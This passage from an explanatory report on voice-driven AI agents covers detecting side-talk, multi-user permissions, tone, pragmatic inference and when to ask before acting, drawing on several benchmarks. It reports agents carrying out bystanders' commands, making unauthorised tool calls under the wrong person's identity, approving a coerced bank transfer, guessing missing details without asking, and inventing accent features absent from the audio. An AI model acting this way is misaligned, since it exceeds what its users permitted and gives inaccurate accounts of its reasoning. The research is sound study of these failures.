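3. It asked aloud "to whom?" and matched part of the couple's continuing talk to a name in their contacts.
4. It asked aloud whether to send the message to that contact, and heard "right".

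Amazon called this an "unlikely" string of events. It was probably more likely than four independent mishearings, because the errors shared a cause. The Echo treated two people talking to each other as if they were talking to it. At each step it was listening for a particular kind of answer, and a long conversation contains many words that could be mistaken for a name or a yes.

The device had asked two questions before it acted, more than many agents ask. But "right" is evidence of agreement only if the person heard the question and was answering it. People often say "right" to each other, so an agent that can't tell who they are talking to can't rely on a spoken confirmation.

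### Telling whether the user is addressing the agent

A phone assistant often has a wake word or a button to mark where a command starts. Smart glasses that listen for longer have to separate commands from everything else the wearer says and hears. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of people wearing such glasses in cafés, cars, parks and near construction sites. One task mixes 582 recordings of side-talk, which the assistant should ignore, with 500 genuine requests, so a model that always stayed silent would score about 54%.

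Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.2%, GPT-5 with Whisper transcripts 73.8%, and GPT-4o Audio 66.0%. Letting Gemini reason first raised its score to 91.4% but increased the time before it began to respond from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds.

Using several microphones helped more. The wearer's voice reaches the microphones on the glasses differently from a voice across a table, and these differences indicate where a voice comes from. The researchers trained one version of a model on a single combined audio channel and another on that channel plus a second one. The two-channel version raised accuracy on side-talk from about 85% to 93.9%.

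These scores may overstate the models' ability, because side-talk often differs from a command in its words as well as its source. For example, people are unlikely to ask their glasses "Are you hungry?" *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) removes this clue with a benchmark called VG-Bench. In each of 400 pairs of synthetic recordings, the wearer begins speaking, and then the wearer in one recording and a bystander in the other give a command in the same words. The agent should act on the wearer's command and stay silent after the bystander's. A separate set of 223 human recordings contains people thinking aloud in words that resemble a command, for example while planning or quoting someone else.

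| Model | Right tool for the wearer's command | Silent for the bystander's command | Silent when the user thinks aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96% | 1% | 22% |
| Nemotron-Omni | 84% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77% | 1% | 57% |
| Kimi-Audio | 53% | 14% | 31% |

(A sixth model, Audio Flamingo 3, wrote its tool calls in a format the scoring program didn't accept.)

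Kimi-Audio ignored bystanders most often, but it also failed to pick the right tool for nearly half of the wearer's commands. The other models interpreted most commands correctly and carried them out almost regardless of who spoke. If a friend of the speaker in the Dina example joked "and cancel everything on Friday", most of these models would probably try to do it.

Training largely fixed the problem on VG-Bench. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on similar examples, it stayed silent for 73 of 80 new bystander commands and still chose the right tool for every command from the wearer. But the bystanders in those recordings also sounded far away and spoke after a 0.6-second gap. When a bystander sounded as close as the wearer, the trained model stayed silent only 35% to 50% of the time, depending on the gap. Training on more varied distances and gaps raised this to between 66%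 and 83%, but the model then got 83% of WearVox's tool calls right instead of 90%.

The bystander rule in VG-Bench is also stricter than many people would want. Someone cooking with wet hands may want a partner to finish the command.

### Who is entitled to give the command

An agent can recognise a speaker's voice without knowing which commands that person is allowed to give. A colleague might be allowed to see when Dina is free but not to move her meetings, and a child in the car might be allowed to ask for music but not a new destination.

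*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents that several people share. Language models with synthetic voices play the users, each with private goals and permissions, and react to what the agent says and does. In one scenario, a parent must reach the airport by ten, and a child interrupts to ask for a detour to a park. The agent must check whether the detour leaves enough time and get the parent's approval. A session counts as a success only if the agent handles every user's request correctly, respects everyone's privacy and leaves the outside systems in the right state.

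In sessions with tools, agents made at least one unauthorised call in 22% to 72% of cases. Such a call either used the wrong person's identity or went beyond what the speaker had asked for or was allowed to do. Many of these sessions still ended with the right result, so the researchers also calculated a stricter score that excludes any session with an unauthorised call:

| Agent | Sessions with the right result | Right result and no unauthorised calls |
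|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% |

The benchmark's programs accept whichever identity the agent gives them. The permission checks that many systems run before an action are useless if the agent reports the wrong speaker. In a restaurant scenario, Cameron, who had no permission to use any tool, asked how many people the booking was for. Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for Avery and looked up the booking under Avery's name. In the same conversation, it refused to split the bill by item for Blake, who was allowed to ask for that, because an earlier attempt to read the booking as Blake had failed.

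The four agents' success rates were 20% to 29% lower, in relative terms, with four to seven users than with two or three. To find out why group conversations are hard, the researchers gave extra help to MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model tested without tools. Making people speak one at a time raised its success rate from 19.4% to 26.8%. Labelling each turn with the speaker, the person addressed and the request it belonged to added only 2.8 points more. The labels were far from enough for this model to reconcile what everyone wanted, though the commercial agents, which are much stronger, might make better use of them.

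### What tone can reveal

Tone can show that a speaker means something different from what the words suggest. In "Move *my* thing with Dina", the stress on "my" may distinguish the speaker's meeting from one that someone else arranged. A slow, rising "Thursday...?" suggests that the speaker hasn't decided, and "Oh sure, invite the whole company" may be a complaint that the guest list is too long. A plain transcript leaves out all of these cues.

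*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested whether four commercial speech models act on a caller's tone when it conflicts with the words. In each simulated call, the tone gave the agent a reason not to take the words at face value. Each model handled each call five times.

| Agent's role | What the caller says | How the caller sounds | What the models did |
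|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call | Nothing is wrong | Crying | Ended the call in 20 of 20 runs |
| Bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer | The transfer is authorised | Frightened | Approved it in 19 of 20 |
| Recruiter for a food drive | Happy to volunteer | Sarcastic | Enrolled the caller in 20 of 20 |

When Bartelds and colleagues played the caller's opening words and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the models (GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus) usually answered correctly. But they didn't use that information when deciding what to do. The models in VG-Bench had a similar weakness. They recognised the command, but its source didn't affect whether they acted.

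Instructions helped in only one of the three calls. When told to notice the caller's tone and not to act on the words alone if the caller sounded distressed, coerced or insincere, the models referred the frightened caller's transfer to bank staff in 15 of 20 runs. With the same instruction, they kept the line open for the crying caller in only one of 20 runs, although they mentioned the distress more often.

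The voices were synthetic, the emotions were strong, and there were only a few runs per call. Everyday commands carry much subtler signals, such as a slight hesitation before "everyone", and these results give little reason to expect current agents to act on those signals.

### Reading too much into a voice

An agent that gave tone more weight could also make new mistakes. When a milder instruction told GPT Realtime 2 only to pay attention to how the caller sounded, the model referred the frightened caller's transfer to staff in three of five runs, and did the same for the calm caller. The instruction made the model more likely to refer transfers, but no better at telling the two callers apart. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, the one model that heard emotion poorly, judged the calm bank customer to be frightened in all 20 trials. People make this error too, though less often. Five listeners heard distress,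 fear or sarcasm in four of their 15 judgements of the neutral recordings.

The models also described things that weren't in the voice. When speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, most models usually named the accent of the country in the passage. Given a recording of an Australian man reading about Italy, GPT Realtime 2 labelled his accent Italian and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording. When older adults read lines written for a child, it estimated their ages at around five. So an explanation that refers to someone's voice doesn't prove that the model based its judgement on the voice.

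When an agent takes commands, the most likely harm is that it overrules someone who meant what they said. People hesitate because they are undecided, but also because they are tired, have a stammer or are speaking a second language. If the speaker in the Dina example says "Thursday" doubtfully, the agent could reasonably hold the emails for a moment in case a correction follows, but it would have much less reason to assume that the speaker wanted Wednesday.

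## Filling in what the speaker left out

After an agent has heard a complete command that was meant for it, it still has to work out what the speaker left unsaid, such as the start time in the Dina command. People routinely fill such gaps without noticing, and theories of how they do it are a useful guide to what an agent has to do.

### From what someone says to what they want

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation normally cooperate. Under his cooperative principle, each contribution should suit the purpose of the conversation at that point, which roughly means saying enough but not too much, and being truthful, relevant and clear. Because listeners expect this, they can draw conclusions from how someone said something as well as from its literal meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which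 is phrased as a question, though the listener usually closes the door rather than answering "Yes".

Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, studied such requests by having a caller telephone 950 local merchants with ordinary questions. In one experiment, the caller asked restaurants about credit cards in several different ways. The table shows how many of those that could have answered "yes" also said, or said instead, which cards they took:

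| Caller's question | Named the cards they took |
|---|---|
| "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" | 6% |
| "Do you accept credit cards?" | 54% |
| "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" | 89% |

According to Clark, the restaurateurs worked out the caller's plan from the wordings she could have chosen but didn't. A caller with one card would name it and need only a "yes." A caller who asks about "any kinds" probably has several cards but not all of them, so she needs the list.

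Conventional wording also affects how literally people take a question. Clark estimated that 16% of bank clerks took "Can you tell me...?" as a serious question about their ability to answer, compared with 35% for the less idiomatic "Are you able to tell me...?"

Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station. It treated each utterance as a step in a plan and worked back from the words to the speaker's goal. The right response depends on that goal. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time, but a parent who asks it while dropping a child at the station may only want to hear "yes".

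### Why these words and not others

The rational speech act model makes this reasoning precise. As *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains, it imagines a literal listener, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker's choice:

```
literal listener:    L0(meaning | words) is equal for every meaning the words fit
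speaker:             S1(words | meaning) ∝ exp(log L0(meaning | words) − cost(words))
pragmatic listener:  L1(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × S1(words | meaning)
```

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener scores each meaning and then scales the scores to add up to 1.

Suppose there are three objects on a table, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word says "blue". A literal listener would consider the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. If every word takes the same effort to say, the model predicts that this speaker would say "blue" a third of the time, while a speaker who meant the blue square would say it half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

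If the calendar contains a budget review, a lunch and a weekly call, all with Dina, "my thing" could mean any of them. Someone who meant the lunch could easily have said "my lunch with Dina", so "thing" is evidence for a meeting with a less memorable name, but only slight evidence, because people also say it out of habit.

In the version of the model in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018), the speaker balances how well a phrase identifies the meaning against how much effort it takes. The effort term matters for speech because recalling a meeting's exact title takes effort, so leaving the title out is weak evidence of which meeting the speaker meant.

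### Adding the sound

These models assume that the listener heard the words correctly. For spoken input, the agent also has to allow for several possible wordings:

```
P(intent | audio, context) ∝
    P(intent | context) × Σ [ P(wording | intent) × P(audio | wording) ]
```

The prior, P(intent | context), is how likely each intent was before the person spoke. The sum has a term for every possible wording, which multiplies the probability that someone with this intent would use those words by the probability that the words would produce this sound.

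Suppose the audio favours "Dana" over "Dina" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the calendar makes a request about Dina nine times as likely. If the speaker always uses the right name and would phrase both requests the same way, the calculation is short:

| Person meant | Prior | Fit with the audio | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86 |
| Dana | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14 |

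The agent should believe the speaker meant Dina, even though the sound was closer to "Dana". Whether 0.86 is high enough to act on is a separate decision.

By summing over wordings, the agent can allow for slips of the tongue. If people say the wrong one of these two names 5% of the time, the score for Dina becomes 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.369. The score for Dana becomes 0.059, and the probability of Dina still rounds to 0.86.

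An agent can make this calculation only if the recogniser passes on both names and how well each fits the sound. The recogniser's confidence scores may be poor substitutes for the numbers in the table, because they can already include its estimate of how common each name is. The formula also assumes that intent affects the sound only through the choice of words, so it ignores the doubtful tone of "Thursday...?".

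### When the prior is wrong

Now suppose the speaker did say "Dana", perhaps because the speaker and Dana have just arranged their first meeting. The recogniser correctly ranked "Dana" higher, but the numbers are the same as before, so the agent still concludes that the speaker meant Dina.

Clearer audio doesn't necessarily fix this. If the recogniser gives "Dana" 0.8 and "Dina" 0.2, Dina's score is 0.18 and Dana's is 0.08, so Dina still gets a probability of 0.69. The agent will choose Dana only if the recogniser gives "Dana" more than nine times the weight it gives "Dina".

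The prior can still be useful on average. If the probabilities are accurate, choosing Dina will be right 86% of the time in cases like the first one. But the mistakes will fall mostly on unusual requests, where the user most needs the agent to listen. An agent that relies on past behavior will assign a low probability to a new colleague, a change of habit or a one-off exception.

More context can help if it is relevant to the request. An email from Dana an hour ago about finding a time to meet should raise her prior far above 0.1. A prior of zero is a harder problem, because the agent will rule out that intent however clearly the speaker states it. An agent that considers only people already in the calendar, for example, can never conclude that the speaker meant someone new.

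### Where the missing details come from

An agent can look for missing details in several places, and each justifies a different kind of inference. For the Dina command, they might help as follows:

| Source | What it can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and files | Which meetings exist, who is invited and which hours are free | Which of several meetings the speaker has in mind |
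| History | The speaker usually keeps the same hour when moving a meeting | Whether today is an exception |
| Stated preferences | The speaker once said "nothing before nine" | Whether the rule covers a case the speaker hadn't thought of |
| Social convention | "Everyone" normally means the people the change affects | Whether this team also tells the manager |
| Evident goal | The new time should be one when Dina can attend | Whether the speaker wants any further help |

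The contents of a screen or file are good evidence of what the speaker could be referring to. If an invitation from Dina is open when the speaker says "move this", the agent can reasonably take "this" to mean that meeting. But a free hour on Thursday shows only that a meeting would fit, and the speaker may have been saving the hour for something else.

An agent can use the speaker's past choices as defaults, but the speaker's current words should override them. Someone who always books the cheapest ride can still ask for a premium one. A stated preference is stronger evidence than a habit, because the habit may not have come from a preference. For example, the speaker may have held every meeting with Dina in the afternoon only because Dina used to work in another time zone.

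Convention is most useful for interpreting ordinary phrases and judging what is polite. It gives the agent good reason to read "Can you let everyone know?" as a request and to write a polite message, but it is weaker evidence of how a particular office does things.

The speaker's evident goal helps an agent choose sensibly between ways of doing what was asked, but it can also lead the agent to do more than that. Perrault and Allen describe a customer who asks "Where are the steaks?" and a store clerk who replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them, though the customer may have meant to get them without help. In their account, such an inference counts as an indirect request only if the hearer believes that the speaker intended it. By that test, checking that Dina is free on Thursday is part of moving the meeting, but booking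 her a taxi because the meeting is now across town would be the agent's own idea, even if it were welcome.

### Inferring the goal from words and actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an explicit model of this inference. In one of its two test environments, a person moves around a grid to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and an assistant can fetch keys or open doors. When there are three red keys and the person says "Can you pass me the red key?", the assistant has to decide which one to fetch.

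CLIPS starts by treating every gem as equally likely. For each gem, it works out a plan for the person and the assistant together, then asks how well that plan explains the person's movements. It assumes that people usually take efficient routes but sometimes don't. It also assumes that an instruction summarises a few important steps of the plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a summary of those steps. As in the formula for speech, CLIPS adds up the possibilities, in this case the different commands (c) that could lie behind the same utterance (u):

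```
P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | plan)
```

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible. In one problem, the person asked it to unlock a red door when there were two. It was unsure which gem the person wanted, so it opened the door that led to both likely ones. In another, the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, so it fetched both.

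The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 of these problems and on 25 in a simulated home, and compared it with versions that had less evidence. The table shows the average probability each version gave to the person's true goal:

| Evidence | Keys and gems | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A perfect score was impossible because some problems left more than one goal possible. The hundred people who judged the gem problems averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, scored 0.29.

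In CLIPS, the model learns only from the person's actions, because an assistant that has stood still so far shouldn't treat its own inaction as evidence that the person doesn't need help. Personal agents need a similar rule. An agent that chose Thursday for the last three meetings shouldn't conclude from the calendar that the user likes Thursdays.

The main limit of CLIPS is scale, because it considers every possible goal. This is easy with four gems but impractical for everything someone might ask of a phone. CLIPS also can't ask the person a question.

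Later systems mostly replace the explicit calculation with a language model's reasoning. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) gives a language model rules based on Grice's principles in the same world of keys and gems, where some instructions are incomplete, irrelevant or invalid. FISER has a language model reason about the human's goal first and then turn it into actions.

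*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 400 written household scenes in which a person does several things and then asks a robot for an object. With GPT-5, the FISER method found the right object in 81% of scenes when the request was literal, but in only 18% when the robot had to infer the goal from what the person had been doing. The success rate was 8% when the robot also had to reason about the choice of words, and 7% when the request was ambiguous even to a careful reader.

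The text described every relevant object, so the difficulty was in the reasoning. Giving the model generated descriptions and pictures of each step made no significant difference, as one would expect if the pictures only repeated what was in the text. The model had one attempt at each scene and couldn't ask questions, so its results on the hardest scenes depend partly on luck. The fall from 81% to 18% is more informative, because the person's earlier actions were supposed to reveal the goal.

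### Personal history and iPrefBench

Real assistants know more about their users than these robots do. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with that knowledge. The researchers filled a simulated iPhone with data for 26 apps about one fictional person, Jordan Avery, and gave the agents a log of 3,051 past events. The agents then attempted 130 tasks with missing details. Each detail was either inferable from the log or "ask-only", meaning known only to the user. For example, given "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from the log but has to ask for the time and the number of people.

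A language model played the user and answered only what the agent asked. To succeed at a task, an agent had to carry out every operation and get every personal detail right:

| Agent | Operations completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 76% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 74% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 69% | 40% | 36% |
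| Kimi K3 | 86% | 73% | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78% | 68% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 68% | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78% | 62% | 29% | 26% |

The agents could operate the phone well, but they often did the wrong thing for this user and rarely asked for help. Claude Opus 5 asked about 44% of the details that agents could learn only by asking, the highest share of any agent, but about a third of its requests for information were unnecessary.

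Ning and colleagues read failed attempts by two of the agents. Sometimes the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user, then decided against it. In other cases, the agent did not recognise that a detail was missing. When a command to book a round trip gave no dates, one agent left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged.

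The researchers deliberately made such guesses less likely to succeed on the benchmark by trying to choose ask-only answers that differed from the app's defaults. Success rates may be higher in everyday use, where a default will sometimes be what the user wanted. The Dina command carries a similar risk, since a calendar program may fill in a start time that the speaker never considered.

More history helped agents infer users' habits, but it didn't help them notice which details were missing from the history. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The full log brought no further improvement. With more history, the agent asked fewer pointless questions, but the share of ask-only details it asked about also fell, from 34% with no history to 21% with the full log.

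Eleven of the tasks tested the failure in the Dana example by giving an instruction that contradicted the user's habits. Another ten involved habits that had recently changed. In both groups, agents completed the operations about as well as on the benchmark as a whole, but scored lower on personal details. The groups are small, but this is the result one would expect if agents give too much weight to users' past habits.

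Telling agents to look for gaps before starting made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and it asked about 85% of the details it could learn only by asking, up from 26%. But it didn't get better at judging which questions were worth asking, and the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%.

### Unstated requirements and vague questions

Language models also fill gaps with habits from their training, which resemble social conventions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how far developers can rely on these habits. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only half of its task's requirements, and the researchers checked whether the answers met the others.

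In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This makes sense if training teaches models what people usually want. Spoken commands often depend on these rarer, situational requirements, such as not telling the others until Dina has agreed.

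Unstated requirements were also met less consistently. Their success rates varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as those of stated requirements. After a model update, success rates fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A small update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A user whose agent has always notified only the people invited to a meeting may stop specifying this, then find that a new version writes to the whole team.

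Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and an open Llama model one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the Llama model 79.7%. These models are old, and newer ones probably handle long lists better, but someone giving a command aloud is unlikely to list 19 requirements anyway.

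*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* looked at the same problem in requests for research reports, comparing the first and final versions of real questions that three junior researchers had put to an agent. In 176 cases, the final version contained something new. Of the first versions in these cases, 45% lacked limits such as a place or period, 37% lacked precise terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

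The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions. Removing the limits or the precise terms usually made the answers significantly worse, while removing preferences mattered less. The citations remained about as accurate as before, so reports that answered a different question looked equally well supported, and a user would have trouble spotting them.

The agents' searches suggest how this happened. When questions were vaguer, more of the search terms came from neither the question nor anything the agent had found, which suggests that the agents were relying more on what they had learned in training. They also found more new documents but didn't use them more in later searches. An agent can't find out which country or decade the user had in mind by searching more.

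Stating an assumption didn't reliably preserve the quality of an agent's answer. For three of the four kinds of vague question, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing the gap. The researchers suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. If so, stating an assumption didn't cause the greater loss, but it didn't make up for it either.

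### From typed requests to spoken ones

All the agent tests described so far in this section used written requests. Their results may not carry over to speech, since agents could do better with spoken requests in some ways and worse in others.

In iPrefBench, the researchers chose which details to remove, while real speakers often leave out what seems obvious, which may be easier to infer. But speakers in the chart study gave fewer exact details than typists, so an agent may have more gaps to fill when people speak. If speakers also explain their reasons more often, as people who like dictating believe, the agent will have better evidence about their goals.

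A misheard word leaves no obvious gap in the command. The distinction between details an agent can infer and those it has to ask about doesn't cover details that the speaker gave but the speech recogniser changed.

The closest test with real audio is *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to CLIPS. It used recordings of five people giving 280 household instructions to a robot, versions of those recordings with background noise, and synthetic voices for foreign accents and mispronounced words. The system transcribes the instruction and uses a language model to turn it into a task. The robot accepts the task if it is valid and likely enough given the transcript. Otherwise, the system infers what the person is doing from their actions and combines that with the transcript, much as the formula combines the calendar with the sound.

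SIFToM chose the right task 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the same recogniser and language model without the context. Gemini, which received the audio and a description of the person's actions, scored 70%, and human listeners scored 80%. All of the listeners' wrong choices still helped with the job, usually by bringing the right item in the wrong quantity. Among the systems, 70% of SIFToM's wrong choices helped, compared with under 40% of the others'.

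A robot that uses context only when the transcript seems doubtful is less likely to override an unusual request, because it accepts clear and valid requests without checking them against context. But a misheard request can also be clear and valid. If the recogniser turns "tomato" into "potato" and there is a potato in the kitchen, the robot may never consult the context that would have corrected the error.

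SIFToM also needs a complete list of possible goals in advance. In a demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal, which the recogniser transcribed as "Can you pass the CD box?" There was no CD in sight, so the robot correctly inferred that the person wanted the cereal box. If the person had wanted a CD from the next room and CDs weren't on the list, the robot could not have inferred this.

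## Deciding whether to act, confirm or ask

When the calendar and the sound together make it 86% likely that the speaker meant Dina, whether the agent should act on that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### Five possible responses

An agent has more choices than acting or asking:

| Response | What it might do with the Dina command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Move the budget review and email the people invited | The speaker learns about a mistake late, or never |
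| Act and announce the assumption | Do the same, then say "I've moved the budget review with Dina to Thursday at ten" | The speaker may not be listening, and the emails have already gone |
| Confirm first | Say "Move the budget review with Dina to Thursday at ten?" and wait | The speaker may say "yes" without checking |
| Ask an open question | Say "Which meeting do you mean?" | The speaker has to do more work, and the agent may mishear the answer |
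| Do the reversible part and hold the rest | Move the meeting, draft the email and wait before sending it | The job stays unfinished until the speaker replies |

A confirmation works best when one interpretation is much more likely than the others. If the speaker has three equally likely meetings with Dina, asking "the budget review?" will be wrong two times out of three, so the agent would do better to ask which meeting the speaker means.

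The last response requires the agent to identify which steps it can undo. Many calendar programs notify everyone invited as soon as a meeting moves, so an agent that moves the meeting but holds the email may already have told them.

### Conversation as a decision under uncertainty

Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz, researchers at Microsoft, treated such choices as a problem in decision theory. In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000), they proposed that a dialogue system should estimate how likely each of the user's possible goals is, and then choose the action with the best expected result:

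```
expected utility(action) = Σ [ P(goal | evidence) × utility(action, goal) ]
```

The sum covers every goal the user might have, and asking a question counts as an action like any other. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely enough to change what the system does next.

Paek and Horvitz built on Clark's work on grounding with a system that tracked its uncertainty at several levels: whether the user was attending to it, whether it had caught the words, whether it knew what the user intended, and whether the conversation as a whole was on track. The right response depends on the level. If the agent didn't catch the name, it should ask the speaker to repeat it, but if it heard "my thing with Dina" perfectly and doesn't know which meeting to move, repetition won't help.

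In speech, the answer to a question can be misheard too. Later dialogue managers therefore carried their uncertainty from one turn to the next. Young, Gašić, Thomson and Williams reviewed them in *POMDP-Based Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems* (2013). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of how to act when the true state of things is hidden. Here the hidden state (s) includes the user's goal, and the system keeps a probability for each possible state, called its belief (b). After taking an action (a) and hearing something new (o′), it updates the belief:

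```
b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′, a) × Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) ]
```

The sum accounts for possible changes in the user's goal since the last turn. The term before it is the probability of hearing this response if the state is now s′.

For the Dina command, the agent starts with a probability of 0.857 for Dina and 0.143 for Dana, or odds of six to one. Suppose the agent asks "Dina?", the recogniser gets "yes" and "no" right 90% of the time, and the speaker's goal stays the same. If the agent hears "yes", the odds rise to 54 to one and the probability of Dina to 0.98. If it hears "no", the probability of Dina falls to 0.4. The agent shouldn't switch to Dana on that basis, since it may have misheard the answer.

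These systems learned or calculated a policy, a rule for choosing an action from the current belief, that earned the most reward over a whole conversation. In a small example from Williams and Young's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems* (2007), a voicemail system must work out whether a caller wants to save or delete a message. The right action earns 5 points, and asking a question loses 1. Saving a message the caller wanted to delete loses 10, and deleting one the caller wanted to keep loses 20. Saving therefore has a positive expected score only if the system is more than about 67% sure the caller wants to save, and deleting only if it is more than 80% sure the caller wants to delete.

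Like CLIPS, this approach needs a list of possible goals, so it suited narrow tasks such as finding a restaurant. Today's language models usually act without explicitly calculating how likely each goal is, but whether they should ask still depends on how the inconvenience of a question compares with the harm of a mistake.

### A rule for asking

An agent deciding about a single question needs four quantities:

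- p, its confidence in the best interpretation
- L, the cost of acting on a wrong interpretation
- r, the share of errors that the question would fix
- c, the cost of asking

If the agent acts at once, it pays L whenever it is wrong. If it asks, it always pays c, and it still pays L for the errors that the question fails to fix:

```
expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × L
expected cost of asking = c + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L
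```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the rule, which is to ask when

```
(1 − p) × r × L > c
```

The left side is the expected saving from asking. In the Dina example, p is 0.857. Suppose that the speaker takes 150 seconds to find and undo a wrong move, which is L, and that a short question and answer take 10 seconds. For the emails, suppose that nine people each lose 200 seconds to a wrong message, so L is 1,800 seconds.

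| Action | L | r | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting | 150 s | 0.9 | 19.3 s | Ask |
| Move the meeting | 150 s | 0.3 | 6.4 s | Act |
| Email everyone | 1,800 s | 0.9 | 231.7 s | Ask |
| Email everyone | 1,800 s | 0.3 | 77.2 s | Ask |

The value of r depends on the question and on how carefully the speaker answers it. Asking "Dina, or Dana from finance?" might fix nine errors in ten, while "Shall I go ahead?" might fix three, because a speaker who doesn't know the agent misheard has no reason to say no. When a mistake would do little harm, a poor question isn't worth asking.

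Under the same rule, an agent should act without asking only if its confidence is at least 1 − c/(rL). With the poor question, this threshold is 78% for moving the meeting and 98% for sending the emails. An agent that is 86% confident should therefore move the meeting without asking, but ask before sending the emails. If a developer sets one threshold for every action, the agent will ask too often about the calendar or too rarely about the emails.

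Announcing an assumption makes some mistakes quicker to fix. If the announcement takes 2 seconds, the speaker catches 60% of mistakes at once, and fixing one on the spot takes 20 seconds, the expected time lost is 2 + 0.143 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 150), or 12.3 seconds. The average is 21.5 seconds for acting silently, 12.1 for asking the good question and 25.0 for asking the poor one. For moving a meeting, an announcement is about as good as a good question and doesn't require the speaker to answer. It helps much less with an email, because nobody can fix a sent email in 20 seconds.

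### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. If the agent puts p at 95% but is right only 86% of the time, it will calculate that the good question saves 6.8 seconds instead of 19.3, and act when it should have asked. Language models are often overconfident in this way. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had GPT-5.1 report its confidence while it shopped online, did household tasks in a text simulation and used simulated websites. Its confidence exceeded its success rate with every prompt in every test, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points.

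An agent may also be wrong in a way it hasn't accounted for. If it chooses between Dina and Dana without checking whether Dina should agree to the new time first, its 86% covers only the choice of name. Small doubts can also add up. If the name, the meeting and the time are each 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

Seconds are a poor measure of some harms. Spending more time can't repair the harm from a deleted database or a message that reveals someone's illness, and the people harmed may never have agreed to let an agent take the risk. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing a whole day as equal to the certain loss of about 14 minutes, and many people would rather have the certain loss. For actions that risk such harms, a developer can set L very high or require confirmation however confident the agent is.

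The burden of asking changes too. A fourth question in a minute is more annoying than the first, and people who get many questions may start saying "yes" automatically, which lowers r. Once the speaker has put the phone away, c rises from 10 seconds to however long it takes to get their attention again.

### UnderspecBench and the size of a mistake

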